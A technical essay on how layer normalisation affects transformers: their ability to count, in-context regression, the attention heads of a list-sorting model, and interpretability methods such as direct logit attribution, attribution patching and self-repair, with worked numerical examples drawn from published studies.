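Ouellette and colleagues conclude that the standard architecture cannot learn to count in a way that generalises. As a claim about LN this is too strong, because LN preserves ratios, as in the layer-norm hash. A count can therefore survive if the model stores it next to a constant, for example as the vector (n, 1):

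| n | RMSNorm output | Angle from the second axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 1.00) | 45.0° |
| 2 | (1.26, 0.63) | 63.4° |
| 9 | (1.41, 0.16) | 83.7° |
| 10 | (1.41, 0.14) | 84.3° |

If a count n is stored as the vector (n, 1), going from 1 to 2 turns the vector by 18.4 degrees, but going from 9 to 10 turns it by only 0.6 degrees. Large counts are still distinct, but later layers need more precision to separate them. A larger constant makes the steps more even. With (n, 100), each step up to 10 turns the vector by about 0.57 degrees, but because every step is this small, the output weights must be larger.

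The same problem affects models that process numerical data. *xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) represents every number in a text by one learned embedding multiplied by the number's value. It uses a GPT-2-style model, and GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding. This position vector can act as the constant. If it is perpendicular to the learned embedding and equally long, normalisation turns the number x into x/√(x² + 1), ignoring centring. This is 0.71 for x = 1, 0.98 for x = 5 and 0.995 for x = 10.

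According to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), xVal must map its inputs to between −5 and 5 to keep LN from interfering. Encoding a number with sines and cosines avoids the problem because sin² + cos² = 1, so every number's vector has the same length. *NuTime* (2023), a model for time series, instead passes each number through a linear layer and LN with several sizes of bias, then combines the results so that both small and large numbers remain distinguishable.

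### What it costs to count

In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) work out how large a model's weights must be to count in this way. Their model has one attention head and no feed-forward layer. It reads a sequence of spaces and letters ending in a boundary symbol, and must give the number of spaces, n. A linear output at the boundary symbol predicts n, and they round the prediction to the nearest whole number.

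Under post-LN with ε at zero, the boundary symbol provides the constant. Its contribution and that of the spaces can be perpendicular, and the vector then has the angle

θ = arctan(ωn)

where ω is the size of one space's contribution relative to the boundary symbol's. The (n, 1) example is the case ω = 1. LN cancels the factor by which softmax divides both contributions, so it undoes the averaging that blocked the count in the grid task, as long as there is a constant to compare with.

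A linear output can then predict

n̂ = n / √(1 + ω²n²)

which is too low by at most ω²n³/2. For counts up to 100, ω = 0.001 is small enough, since n = 100 gives 99.504 and rounds correctly. The output must then magnify the differences between counts by 1/ω, or 1,000. Without LN, the corresponding softmax solution needs a magnification of about 20,000. LN needs less because the count enters its divisor as a square. If the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the boundary symbol, the softmax divisor grows by 10 per cent but LN's by only 0.5 per cent.

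Shaffy and colleagues then ask how high the limit on each learned vector's length must be for the model to count correctly in sequences of up to L tokens. The table shows how this minimum limit grows with L for softmax models of a fixed width.

| Model | Growth of the limit | When L doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN with gain | L^(3/4) | 1.7 times |
| No normalisation | L | 2 times |
| Pre-LN with gain and bias | L | 2 times |
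| Post-LN without gain or bias | L^(3/2) | 2.8 times |
| Pre-LN without gain or bias | none is enough beyond a finite L | – |

Post-LN is better than no normalisation if it has a gain, and worse if it doesn't. The gain and the output vector are both learned and multiply each other, so they can share the magnification that the output vector would otherwise have to supply alone.

Pre-LN without a gain fails on long sequences because it fixes the length of each token's vector, which limits the attention scores. The model then cannot give the boundary symbol enough weight relative to the spaces. With 16-entry vectors, the failure begins at a sequence length of 110 tokens or fewer. Learned query and key matrices remove this limit, so it would not apply to an ordinary pre-LN transformer.

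Training experiments partly support these results. With vectors of 16 entries and lengths of at most 1,000, training found correct solutions for sequences of up to 1,000 tokens without normalisation, 500 with post-LN and no gain, and 10,000 with post-LN and a gain. As the limit on vector length rose, the first two models improved at about the predicted rates, but the third improved more slowly than predicted, apparently because the optimiser failed to find solutions that the theory guarantees.

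A language model usually chooses a number from a list of tokens instead of producing a continuous value. The counts then only need to be distinguishable, not evenly spaced, and Shaffy and colleagues prove that the weights do not need to grow. However, telling the counts apart requires more numerical precision. In their trained post-LN classifiers, the correct answer's smallest lead over the runner-up fell from about 0.001 for sequences of up to 100 tokens to about 0.000001 for 1,000. At the longer length, only one of three runs classified every input correctly.

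### Other limits on counting

Larger models also struggle to count, but LN is only one possible cause. Yehudai and colleagues leave normalisation out of their theory and still find that counting becomes difficult when the vocabulary has more tokens than the embeddings have dimensions. The tokens' vectors then cannot all be perpendicular, so their counts interfere. One workaround is to compute 1/n, where n is the count, and have the feed-forward layer invert it, but the layer's width must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence.

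Yehudai and colleagues included normalisation in their experiments, where small transformers trained on sequences of 50 tokens failed on longer ones. Four pretrained models also got worse as sequences grew, though Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini made much smaller errors than Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. All four use RMSNorm, so normalisation alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to the greater share of code, mathematics and synthetic data in the training of Qwen and Phi.

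Shaffy and colleagues looked for crowding of large counts in Qwen3-4B and found that, in the last residual stream, neighbouring counts between 91 and 100 were on average only 45 per cent as far apart as those between 1 and 10. This resembles the angle example, but it isn't good evidence for the same mechanism, because all the sequences had 256 items. At a fixed length, even their softmax model without LN can space the counts equally.

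### In-context regression

Layer norm can cause similar problems when a model has to infer a numerical rule from examples in its input. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave small transformers ten examples of a linear function, each an input xᵢ with its target yᵢ, followed by a query input x_q. The function was different for every prompt. One step of gradient descent from zero weights, with learning rate η, predicts

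ŷ = (η/10) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

Attention without softmax can compute this sum directly, with the inputs as keys and the targets as values. A trained one-layer model of this kind made almost the same predictions as the gradient step.

When von Oswald and colleagues put layer norm before the attention layer, the model performed worse and its predictions moved away from those of gradient descent. A two-layer model with layer norm between the layers also did worse than two gradient steps, and adding heads did not help much. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that layer norm loses information about the inputs and targets.

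LN removes information about the length of the query x_q. For a linear function, doubling x_q should double the answer, but LN makes x_q and 2x_q identical, so the one-layer model gives the same prediction for both. The damage is limited in ordinary tests because the inputs have ten random entries between −1 and 1, so their lengths typically vary by only about 14 per cent.

On inputs much larger than those in training, however, the models with LN did better than gradient descent. If all the inputs double, the correct targets double too. The gradient step multiplies three quantities that have each doubled, so its prediction becomes eight times as large. The one-layer model with LN does not change its prediction at all, which is also wrong, but the error is usually much smaller.

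*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that good generalisation on in-context linear regression was harder to obtain with pre-LN, across many training settings. But LN could help with a different algorithm, the exact formula for fitting a straight line. This formula divides by the variance of the inputs, and LN provides a division that attention without softmax lacks. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds a transformer that uses LN for this division, though trained models match it only partly. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), found measurements of the scale consistent with this use of LN in only two of ten training runs.

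Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested twelve-layer models on polynomials. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 when the coefficients were in the training range, 0.04 when the range was twice as wide, and 27 when it was ten times as wide. Least-squares regression stayed exact as the range widened.

The final layer norm explains part of this failure, because it puts a fixed limit on the size of the prediction. But a model that Naim and colleagues trained from scratch without a final layer norm also failed outside the training range. They identify a second cause in the attention layers, which can concentrate on a few examples when the data change, leaving the model with too little information to fit the new function.

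## How layer norm shapes attention heads in a list-sorting transformer

Sorting depends less on a vector's length than counting does. The model only has to put numbers in order, and it can give each number its own embedding, so layer norm need not erase anything the answer depends on. Sorting is therefore useful for studying the other effects of layer norm.

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a small sorting model with and without LN, and with and without weight decay, and followed its attention heads through training. Their earlier forum post, *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* (2024), covers much the same experiments with some extra measurements. Without LN, the model learned slowly and stopped improving at about 90 per cent accuracy. When they also removed weight decay, it sorted perfectly.

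### The model and its task

The model comes from a public puzzle, McDougall's *Mech Interp Challenge October* (2023). Each input contains an unsorted list, a separator token and then the same list sorted. At the separator and at each sorted number, the model must predict the next number.

In the baseline version, each list has ten different numbers from 0 to 50, so the vocabulary has 52 tokens including the separator. The model has a residual stream with 96 entries, one attention layer with two heads of 48 entries each, and no feed-forward layer. Urdshals and Urdshals used the software library TransformerLens, which builds pre-LN models, so the baseline should have one layer norm before the attention layer and another before the unembedding. They trained it on 150,000 lists with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.005.

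The QK and OV tables have an entry for each pair of tokens. They have only 52 rows and 52 columns here, which is small enough to inspect in full. They leave out layer norm's division by the scale, so they describe the heads of an LN model only approximately.

McDougall's solution to the puzzle, in *Mech Interp Challenge November* (2023), uses the list 7, 5, 12, 3, which the model should continue after the separator with 3, 5, 7, 12:

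1. **Starting.** At the separator, the heads attend to the smallest number in the list, 3, and copy it.
2. **Finding the next number.** At 3, the QK circuit gives low scores to numbers up to 3 and high scores to those just above it, with lower scores further up. Suppose that 5 scores 6, 7 scores 4, 12 scores −1 and 3 scores −3. The softmax then gives 5 an attention weight of 0.88 and 7 a weight of 0.12, with almost nothing left for the others.
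3. **Copying it.** The largest entries in the OV table lie on the diagonal, so attending to 5 mainly raises the logit of 5.

The same steps at 5 produce 7, and at 7 they produce 12.

Attention alone is less reliable when numbers are close together. McDougall found that the model often attends more to the second number up than to the first, but still predicts correctly. The OV circuit compensates, because attending to a number also raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones.

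For example, suppose the current number is 20 and the list also contains 21 and 22, with attention weights of 0.45 and 0.55. Suppose also that full attention to a number raises its own logit by 10, raises the logit of the number below it by 4 and lowers the logit of the number above it by 2. The logit of 21 then rises by 4.5 + 2.2 = 6.7 and the logit of 22 by 5.5 − 0.9 = 4.6, so the model correctly predicts 21.

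Large jumps are harder to predict because random lists rarely contain them. In the baseline model of Urdshals and Urdshals, the parts of the QK table that handle only large jumps each covered less than half a per cent of the training predictions. The mean loss in these parts was 0.30 to 0.62, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 in the common parts.

One head is enough for the task. Bagiński and Kolly (2023), in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, found the same preference for the nearest larger number in a one-head model, and more complex algorithms in models with more heads. The one-head model in Urdshals and Urdshals' experiments reached 100 per cent accuracy after about 100 steps. The second head is therefore spare capacity, which training can use in several ways.

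### How two heads divide the work

In **vocabulary-splitting**, each head copies numbers from its own ranges. One head of McDougall's model handled roughly 28 to 37, and the other handled most of the rest. The diagonal of each head's OV table is positive over that head's ranges.

In **copy-suppression**, both heads attend to the same numbers across the whole range, but one copies them and the other lowers their logits. The suppressing head's OV table has a negative diagonal. McDougall and others had already described such a head in GPT-2.

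Sometimes training leaves one head with tables orders of magnitude smaller than the other's, so that a single head does nearly all the sorting.

The outcome depends strongly on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. The baseline lists have a mean gap of 4.7 and produce vocabulary-splitting. Urdshals and Urdshals also built lists with a mean gap of about 5 but varied the variance of the gaps. When the variance was 6.8 or less, one head did the sorting. Between 7.6 and 10.5 the model developed copy-suppression, and at 10.8 or more its heads split the vocabulary. These thresholds don't hold for all lists. With 22 numbers per list and a mean gap of 2.3, the heads split the vocabulary at a variance of only 2.6.

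Their explanation is that less varied lists give the model little use for a second head, so weight decay shrinks it. A head with small weights cannot dominate any range of numbers, but it can still make small corrections across the whole range. All these runs used layer norm, so we don't know whether removing it would change the thresholds.

When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, accuracy stayed the same, but the loss rose slightly and the predictions became less confident. The head therefore made the model more confident, whereas copy-suppression in GPT-2 tends to reduce overconfidence. They suggest that copy-suppression adjusts confidence in both models to suit their accuracy, which is 100 per cent in the sorting model and much lower in GPT-2.

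A head that attends mostly to the right number and suppresses what it attends to should reduce that number's lead, so the negative diagonal alone does not explain how this works. Something else must outweigh the suppression, perhaps other entries in the OV table or a change in the scale of the final layer norm.

### The local learning coefficient

To measure how complex a model's solution is, Urdshals and Urdshals use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. (This ε is unrelated to the constant in layer norm.) As ε gets smaller,

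V(ε) ≈ c · ε^LLC · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, usually less important than the exponent. A smaller LLC means that more settings work about equally well, so the solution is simpler in this sense.

Suppose the loss is w², where w is the only weight. The loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide.

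Researchers estimate the LLC of a real model by taking random steps near the trained weights and measuring how much the average loss rises. The estimate depends on the sampling settings, which differed between the runs with and without LN, so comparing LLC values within a run is safer than comparing them between runs. The theory also assumes that the model is at a minimum, which is never quite true during training, so the ranking of the values is more reliable than their size.

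Urdshals and Urdshals compare the LLC with circuit rank, the total rank of the QK and OV tables. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. Each of the four tables starts at rank 48, the width of a head, so the total starts at 192.

### Stages in the baseline model

The baseline model learned to sort in about 100 steps. During this time the loss fell sharply and the LLC rose, while circuit rank stayed constant. Both heads then copied overlapping ranges of numbers, and the loss and LLC changed little.

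At about step 1,000, the heads began to split the vocabulary between them. The LLC and circuit rank fell, as did the loss on lists like those in training, but the loss on lists with smaller gaps did not improve. Long after the LLC had settled, the QK tables developed clear triangular regions that matched the ranges each head copied.

Urdshals and Urdshals interpret the fall in the LLC as a sign that vocabulary-splitting is simpler than having two heads do overlapping work. This seems reasonable, but the LLC also fell slightly at about the same time in the one-head model, which has no second head to share the work. Other changes must contribute, such as the regular stripes that formed in the one-head model's OV table. The forum post acknowledges that the link between splitting and the LLC is not conclusive.

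### Removing layer norm and weight decay

The table compares the four combinations. Symmetry and head overlap are measures from the forum post, explained below.

| Condition | Result | When it could sort | LLC falls | Circuit rank | Peak symmetry | Head overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN and weight decay | 100% accuracy | about step 100 | from about step 1,000 | falls along with the LLC | 1.75 | second lowest |
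| No LN | about 90% accuracy | structure forms at steps 18,000–27,000 | from about step 27,000 | collapses at steps 71–348 | 1.25 | lowest |
| No weight decay | lowest loss of the four | by step 133 | steps 1,985–10,066 | constant | 0.8 | second highest |
| Neither | 100% accuracy | by step 391 | from about step 400 to 10,000 | constant | 0.35 | highest, about 0.6 |

Without LN but with weight decay, the tables soon settled into what Urdshals and Urdshals call a dipole-like pattern. The pattern was very regular and low-rank, but the model reached only 20 per cent accuracy. Stripes parallel to the diagonal appeared in the OV table between steps 18,298 and 27,194, and accuracy then improved. The loss did not level off until step 60,060, and accuracy never reached 100 per cent.

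Of the two measures of complexity, circuit rank fell while the model still could not sort, but the LLC began to fall only after useful structure had formed. Low rank alone is therefore a poor sign that a model has found a good simple solution.

The ceiling of about 90 per cent appeared only when LN was missing and weight decay was present. The baseline, which has both, sorted perfectly, and so did the run with neither. LN is therefore not necessary for perfect sorting, and weight decay alone does not cause the ceiling.

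An independent model also supports this conclusion. Qi and Zhong (2023) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer without normalisation to sort ten different numbers from 0 to 14, and it sorted every possible set correctly. They used a weight decay of 0.0001, a fiftieth of the value in Urdshals and Urdshals' experiments, so a little weight decay does not necessarily prevent perfect sorting without LN. Their task is much easier, though, with only 3,003 possible sorted lists.

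The ceiling may also depend on the learning rate. Models without LN often need a lower rate, and Urdshals and Urdshals did not search for the best one in each ablation condition. They repeated the baseline with three random seeds and found that the number of ranges varied by at most one, but they reported no such check for the ablations. A different seed might give the model without LN a different final accuracy or a much shorter delay.

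### Twenty per cent without reading the list

The model may reach 20 per cent accuracy during the early collapse without using the unsorted list, by starting with 0 and then always adding one to the current number. When a list contains 10 of the 51 numbers, the smallest is 0 in 10/51 of cases, or 19.6 per cent, and the next sorted number is one more than the current number equally often. No strategy that ignores the list does better on average.

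If the reported accuracy counts each predicted number separately, the model may have learned little more than this rule. It could apply the rule without its attention heads, because the current number's embedding also reaches the unembedding directly through the residual stream.

A very low-rank table would also explain why the heads were of little use. In a rank-one table, every row is a multiple of the same pattern, so the largest entry in each row is in one of only two columns, depending on whether the multiple is positive or negative. The OV circuit of such a head can therefore favour only two outputs across all the numbers it might attend to, while sorting needs a different output for each number.

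### Why weight decay might trap the model

The forum post acknowledges that the 90 per cent ceiling is unexplained. The later paper speculates that weight decay pushes the circuits into simple, low-rank patterns instead of letting them learn to sort.

Other work gives the low-rank part good support. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) studied penalties on two matrices, A and B, that affect a model only through their product, as the query and key matrices do. They proved that penalising the squared sizes of A and B leads to the same local minima as penalising the sum of the product's singular values, which measure the strengths of its independent patterns. Penalising that sum removes weak patterns completely.

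Kobayashi and colleagues solved a simple linear model in which a penalty of strength λ reduces each singular value by λ and sets those below λ to zero. With λ at 0.4, the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the rank falls from five to three. They also found that weight decay greatly reduced the rank of attention matrices in 125-million-parameter language models.

In the sorting experiments, circuit rank fell with weight decay and stayed constant without it, whether or not the model had LN. Of the two models with weight decay, the one with LN learned to sort before its rank fell, but in the one without LN the rank fell first.

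LN's effect on scale helps to explain this difference. As the example of halved embeddings showed, shrinking the embeddings weakens the attention scores only in a model without LN. If the query and key matrices in such a model halve as well, the score contains four halved factors, since the embedding matrix counts twice. The score's gradient for each matrix keeps three of these factors, so it falls to an eighth. The pull of weight decay only halves, so the gradient becomes four times weaker relative to the decay, which makes further shrinkage more likely.

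With LN, the same gradients only halve, so they stay just as strong relative to the decay. This calculation covers only the attention scores, but it supports the idea that LN protects a small signal from weight decay.

The explanation also depends on how the training code applied weight decay. The paper names Adam as the optimiser but cites the AdamW paper. With AdamW, each step would shrink the weights by 0.001 × 0.005, or 0.0005 per cent. By step 348 the total would be only 0.17 per cent, far too little to remove the tables' initial random patterns. Weight decay would then be an unlikely cause of the early collapse, and the difference between the two runs without LN might even be due to chance.

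The timing fits much better if the code added the decay to the gradient before Adam rescaled it. When the loss gives a weight almost no gradient, that rescaling lets the decay term alone move the weight towards zero by nearly the full learning rate at each step. A weight of 0.1 could lose most of its size in about 200 steps.

Weight decay probably did not create the dipole-like pattern, because a similar pattern appeared at about step 45 in the model with neither LN nor weight decay. By step 391, that model could sort and only traces of the pattern remained. A better explanation is that models without LN pass through this pattern early in training, and weight decay can keep them there.

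This still leaves the final ceiling unexplained, since the model did eventually escape. Its tables may have remained too simple to separate close numbers. According to the forum post, circuit rank rose only slightly when the better solution formed. A low-rank table can still copy every number in principle. For example, a table whose entry for input a and output b is 2ab − b² has rank two, and the largest entry in each row is at b = a. But the correct output leads its neighbours by only 1, while the entries range over thousands. The model would need large weights to make that small lead decisive, and weight decay works against them.

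Training the model without LN at several strengths of weight decay would test this account. If it is right, the delay and the ceiling should both shrink as the decay weakens. Another test would be to turn off weight decay during the low-accuracy phase and measure how quickly the model learns to sort.

### Tidier circuits and better sorting

Urdshals and Urdshals introduced the symmetry measure because sorting should depend on the difference between two numbers, not on their values. The relationship between 10 and 12 should be the same as between 30 and 32, so in an ideal table, entries are equal along any line parallel to the diagonal, except near the edges.

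For each entry, the measure compares two irregularities:

- **across the diagonals**, |Wᵢⱼ − (Wᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₊₁ + Wᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₋₁)/2|
- **along the diagonals**, |Wᵢⱼ − (Wᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁ + Wᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁)/2|

For each entry in the table, the measure subtracts the irregularity along the diagonal from the irregularity across it, then adds up the differences and normalises the total. In a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a diagonal entry has an irregularity of 1 across the diagonal and 0 along it, so it contributes 1 before normalisation.

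Weight decay had a larger effect on symmetry than LN. Removing weight decay lowered the peak by 0.95 with LN and by 0.9 without it. Removing LN lowered the peak by 0.5 with weight decay and by 0.45 without it. The two effects are roughly additive, whereas the effect of each on accuracy depends on whether the other is present.

High symmetry also did not guarantee accurate sorting. The model with weight decay but no LN scored 1.25 for symmetry and stopped at about 90 per cent accuracy, while the model with neither scored 0.35 and sorted perfectly. Weight decay made the tables tidier but did not improve the results on this task. Even the model with LN had a lower loss without weight decay.

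Head overlap compares the tables A and B of two heads:

overlap = 1 − Σ|Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ| / Σ(|Aᵢⱼ| + |Bᵢⱼ|)

The forum post averages this overlap over the QK and OV tables. Identical tables have an overlap of 1, and tables whose non-zero entries are all in different positions have an overlap of 0. If both heads copy with equal strength, and one handles the numbers 0 to 29 while the other handles 20 to 50, they share 10 numbers and their OV diagonals have an overlap of about 0.33.

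Heads with the same role can have a low overlap if they differ in strength. If B has exactly the same pattern as A but is a tenth of the size, the overlap is only 0.18. The model without LN had the lowest overlap, but one of its heads handled most of the vocabulary, so some of the apparent specialisation may just be a difference in strength.

Vocabulary-splitting still appeared in all four conditions. It was weaker without weight decay, where it was clearest for numbers below about 20. LN therefore does not cause the heads to specialise in this task, although it affects when they do so and how regular their tables become.

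Without LN there is no scale to divide by, so a model's tables describe its heads more directly. Even so, the model with neither LN nor weight decay had noisy tables, the least regular of the four. Training without LN removes one obstacle to reading a circuit, but the circuit that forms may be harder to interpret for other reasons.

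## Why layer norm makes circuits hard to read

To explain why a model predicted a particular word, researchers often divide that word's logit into contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each feed-forward layer. If one head contributes 3 out of a total of 4, they know where to look first. The method relies on every component adding its output to the residual stream and on the unembedding being linear. But in a pre-LN model, the final layer norm comes between the residual stream and the unembedding, and it divides the whole stream by a single scale that depends on every component's output.

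### Paths that share a scale

The same idea works for whole paths through a model. Elhage and colleagues show that if layer norm is left out and the attention weights are held fixed, the logits of a one-layer model with no feed-forward layer are a plain sum. One term runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding, and each head adds another that passes through its OV circuit. Deeper models also have paths through several heads in turn. Each path is a product of fixed matrices, so researchers can study it separately.

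Layer norm keeps these paths but scales their weights by a different amount for each token. A path through heads in two successive layers is also divided one more time than a path through the later head alone. If that extra division is by 2 for one token and by 4 for another, the path is twice as strong for the first token, even though the matrices are the same. Elhage and colleagues regard this as the main drawback of their treatment, because it makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

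After running the model on an input and recording the layer norm scales, a researcher can still write the logits as an exact sum of paths. It is harder to predict the effect of removing one of the terms, because the scales would change too.

### Two components and one logit

Suppose a residual stream has two entries and the final normalisation is RMSNorm with gain one. Component a writes (3, 0) and component b writes (0, 4). The logit of interest reads the first coordinate.

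| Components present | Stream | Scale | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | (3, 4) | 3.54 | 0.85 |
| b only | (0, 4) | 2.83 | 0 |
| a only | (3, 0) | 2.12 | 1.41 |

Direct logit attribution (DLA) divides each component's output by the scale from the full run, 3.54. This gives contributions of 0.85 from a and 0 from b, which add up to the logit.

The direct effect of a component is the logit with it minus the logit without it, when only the final norm is recomputed. For a, this is also 0.85. Removing b raises the logit from 0.85 to 1.41, so b's direct effect is −0.57 (before rounding, 0.8485 − 1.4142). The logit doesn't read anything b writes, but b makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks a's contribution.

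The two direct effects add up to only 0.28, far short of the logit. DLA contributions do add up to the logit but, unlike direct effects, they do not predict what happens when a component is removed. Without normalisation, the two measures are identical.

Which measure is more useful depends on the question. If the second coordinate has zero weight in every logit, removing b multiplies every logit by 5/3, which leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged but makes the model more confident. DLA correctly shows that b does not favour any token over another, but it does not show the effect on confidence.

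### How far DLA misses the direct effect

Let S be the scale in the full run and S′ the scale after removing component c. With gain folded in and biases set aside, the two measures are related by

direct effect(c) = DLA(c) − (S/S′ − 1) · (logit − DLA(c))

The error is the relative change in scale multiplied by what all the other components contribute to the logit. In the example, the error for a is zero because no other component contributes to the logit. A single head in a language model usually supplies a small part of a large logit, so even a slight change in scale matters. Suppose a head has a DLA of 0.5, the logit is 10 and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The head's direct effect is then 0.5 − 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.31, which DLA overstates by about 60%.

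Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in three versions of GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average absolute error in the logit of the correct next token by the average size of the direct effect.

| Model | Average error of DLA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 49% | 30–66% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 58% | 39–75% |
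| LN-free model | 0% | 0–0% |

The LN-free model is a copy of GPT-2 that was fine-tuned while its layer norms were replaced with fixed linear maps. Its scale is therefore constant, which gives the two measures the same formula, so its error must be zero. The confidence intervals for the other two models overlap so much that the rise from 49 to 58 per cent may be due to chance.

Part of the 49 per cent may also be harmless, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. Some researchers therefore first shift the logits to average zero. Baroni and colleagues' formulas do not include this step, so an error shared by all tokens would count against DLA.

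### Activation patching and attribution patching

DLA covers only a component's immediate contribution to the logits. A head may matter more because later layers use its output, and researchers look for these indirect effects with activation patching. *Attribution Patching*, Nanda's write-up of work at Anthropic, explains the method with a standard test called indirect object identification (IOI). The first prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", so the next word should be Mary. In the second prompt, Mary gives the bag and the answer is John.

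To patch an activation, the researcher runs the model on the second prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the first. If the answer flips from John to Mary, that activation carries the information about who gave the bag. Each activation needs its own run, so testing each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs.

Attribution patching estimates all of these results from a single gradient. If a is the activation and f is the difference between the logits of Mary and John,

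estimated change = (a_first − a_second) · ∇f(a_second)

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 in the GPT-2 XL example.

For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for individual heads and most layer outputs, but bad for the first feed-forward layer and the residual stream as a whole. Nanda had expected the estimates to be almost perfect for residual stream patches near the final layer, since little computation remains after them, but found that "LayerNorm completely breaks things".

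The derivative of layer norm removes any part of a change that points along the residual stream. A single head's output is small and, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, usually almost perpendicular to the stream, so the derivative removes little of it. A patch that replaces the whole stream can be large and point mostly along the stream, in which case the derivative removes most of it.

Nanda suggests freezing the scale as a possible remedy. The table applies both methods to the two-entry model, starting from the stream (3, 4) in the second prompt.

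| Stream in the first prompt | Actual change in logit | Gradient estimate | Estimate with frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −4) | −1.70 | 0 | −1.70 |
| (4, 3) | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| (3, 0) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

Freezing the scale gives exact results in the top two rows, where the patch doesn't change the stream's length, but fails in the bottom two, where the length changes. The full gradient works well in those bottom rows but fails to capture a complete reversal of direction. Freezing is therefore reasonable for IOI if the two prompts, which differ in one name, produce streams of similar length.

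### A test without layer norm

If layer norm is the main cause of the errors, attribution patching should be more accurate in a model without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 IOI prompts with the same three versions of GPT-2 Small. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is especially inaccurate in models with layer norm.

For each layer, they added up the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the LN-free model's total from that of the ordinary fine-tuned model, so a positive result would mean that removing LN had helped. The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removing LN made no clear difference.

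This is good evidence that layer norm (LN) is not the main problem, at least for this task and this model. But LN could still cause errors in the original GPT-2. The layers of an LN-free model receive inputs that vary more in size, which could make their other nonlinear steps harder to approximate, and the resulting errors might have replaced the ones LN caused. A cleaner test would leave GPT-2 as it is and freeze only the LN scale when computing the gradient.

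The softmax in attention is one likely source of error. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 4 lower than the second's in one prompt and 4 higher in the other. The attention weight on the first token rises from 0.018 to 0.982, an increase of 0.96. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point (its slope is about 0.018), so a linear estimate from the gradient gives an increase of only 8 × 0.018 = 0.14. Feed-forward neurons on a flat part of their activation function cause the same problem.

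Errors also arise when a patch changes two quantities that multiply each other. Replacing a token's residual stream changes both its key, which affects how much attention the token gets, and its value, which the head copies. A gradient accounts for each change separately but not for their product. This error should matter most for residual stream patches, because they change so much at once.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) deal with several of these nonlinear steps together by holding three things constant when they compute the gradient: the layer-norm scale, the attention weights and the factor by which each activation function multiplies its input. On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, estimates for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation with activation patching results of 0.006 using ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 using their method. The residual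 stream also showed some of the largest gains.

Ignoring parts of the derivative makes the estimate better because a derivative describes very small changes, and these patches are large. In the first row of the table above, the true gradient predicts no change, while freezing the scale gives the exact answer.

The improvement could come from freezing any of these quantities. Given the result in LN-free models, freezing attention and the activation functions probably contributed more than freezing layer norm.

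Attribution patching can also overlook components that matter. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found failures that led to many of these false negatives and modified the method to reduce them. False negatives are more serious than false positives when researchers use the method to decide what to examine more closely, because they can check a false positive with activation patching but may never return to a component that seemed unimportant.

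### Self-repair through the scale

Another way to judge a component is to ablate it, which means replacing its output with zeros, an average or its output on other text. The correct token's logit often falls by less than the component's direct logit attribution (DLA) because other parts of the model compensate, which researchers call self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it in seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text and calculated

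self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's DLA

They call the last quantity the change in direct effect, but they compute it with the original scale, so it is DLA in the terms used here. If a head's DLA falls from 0.5 to 0 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Some self-repair occurs even if no later head or neuron responds. The earlier head had a DLA of 0.5, but removing it lowered the logit by only 0.31. The difference of 0.19 counts as self-repair, but it arose because removing the head shortened the residual stream, so the final layer norm divided everything else by a smaller number.

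The explanation requires the scale to fall when a head is removed. Rushing and Nanda expected this because components tend to agree, especially on tokens where a head strongly supports the correct answer. When they agree, the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream's vector shorter.

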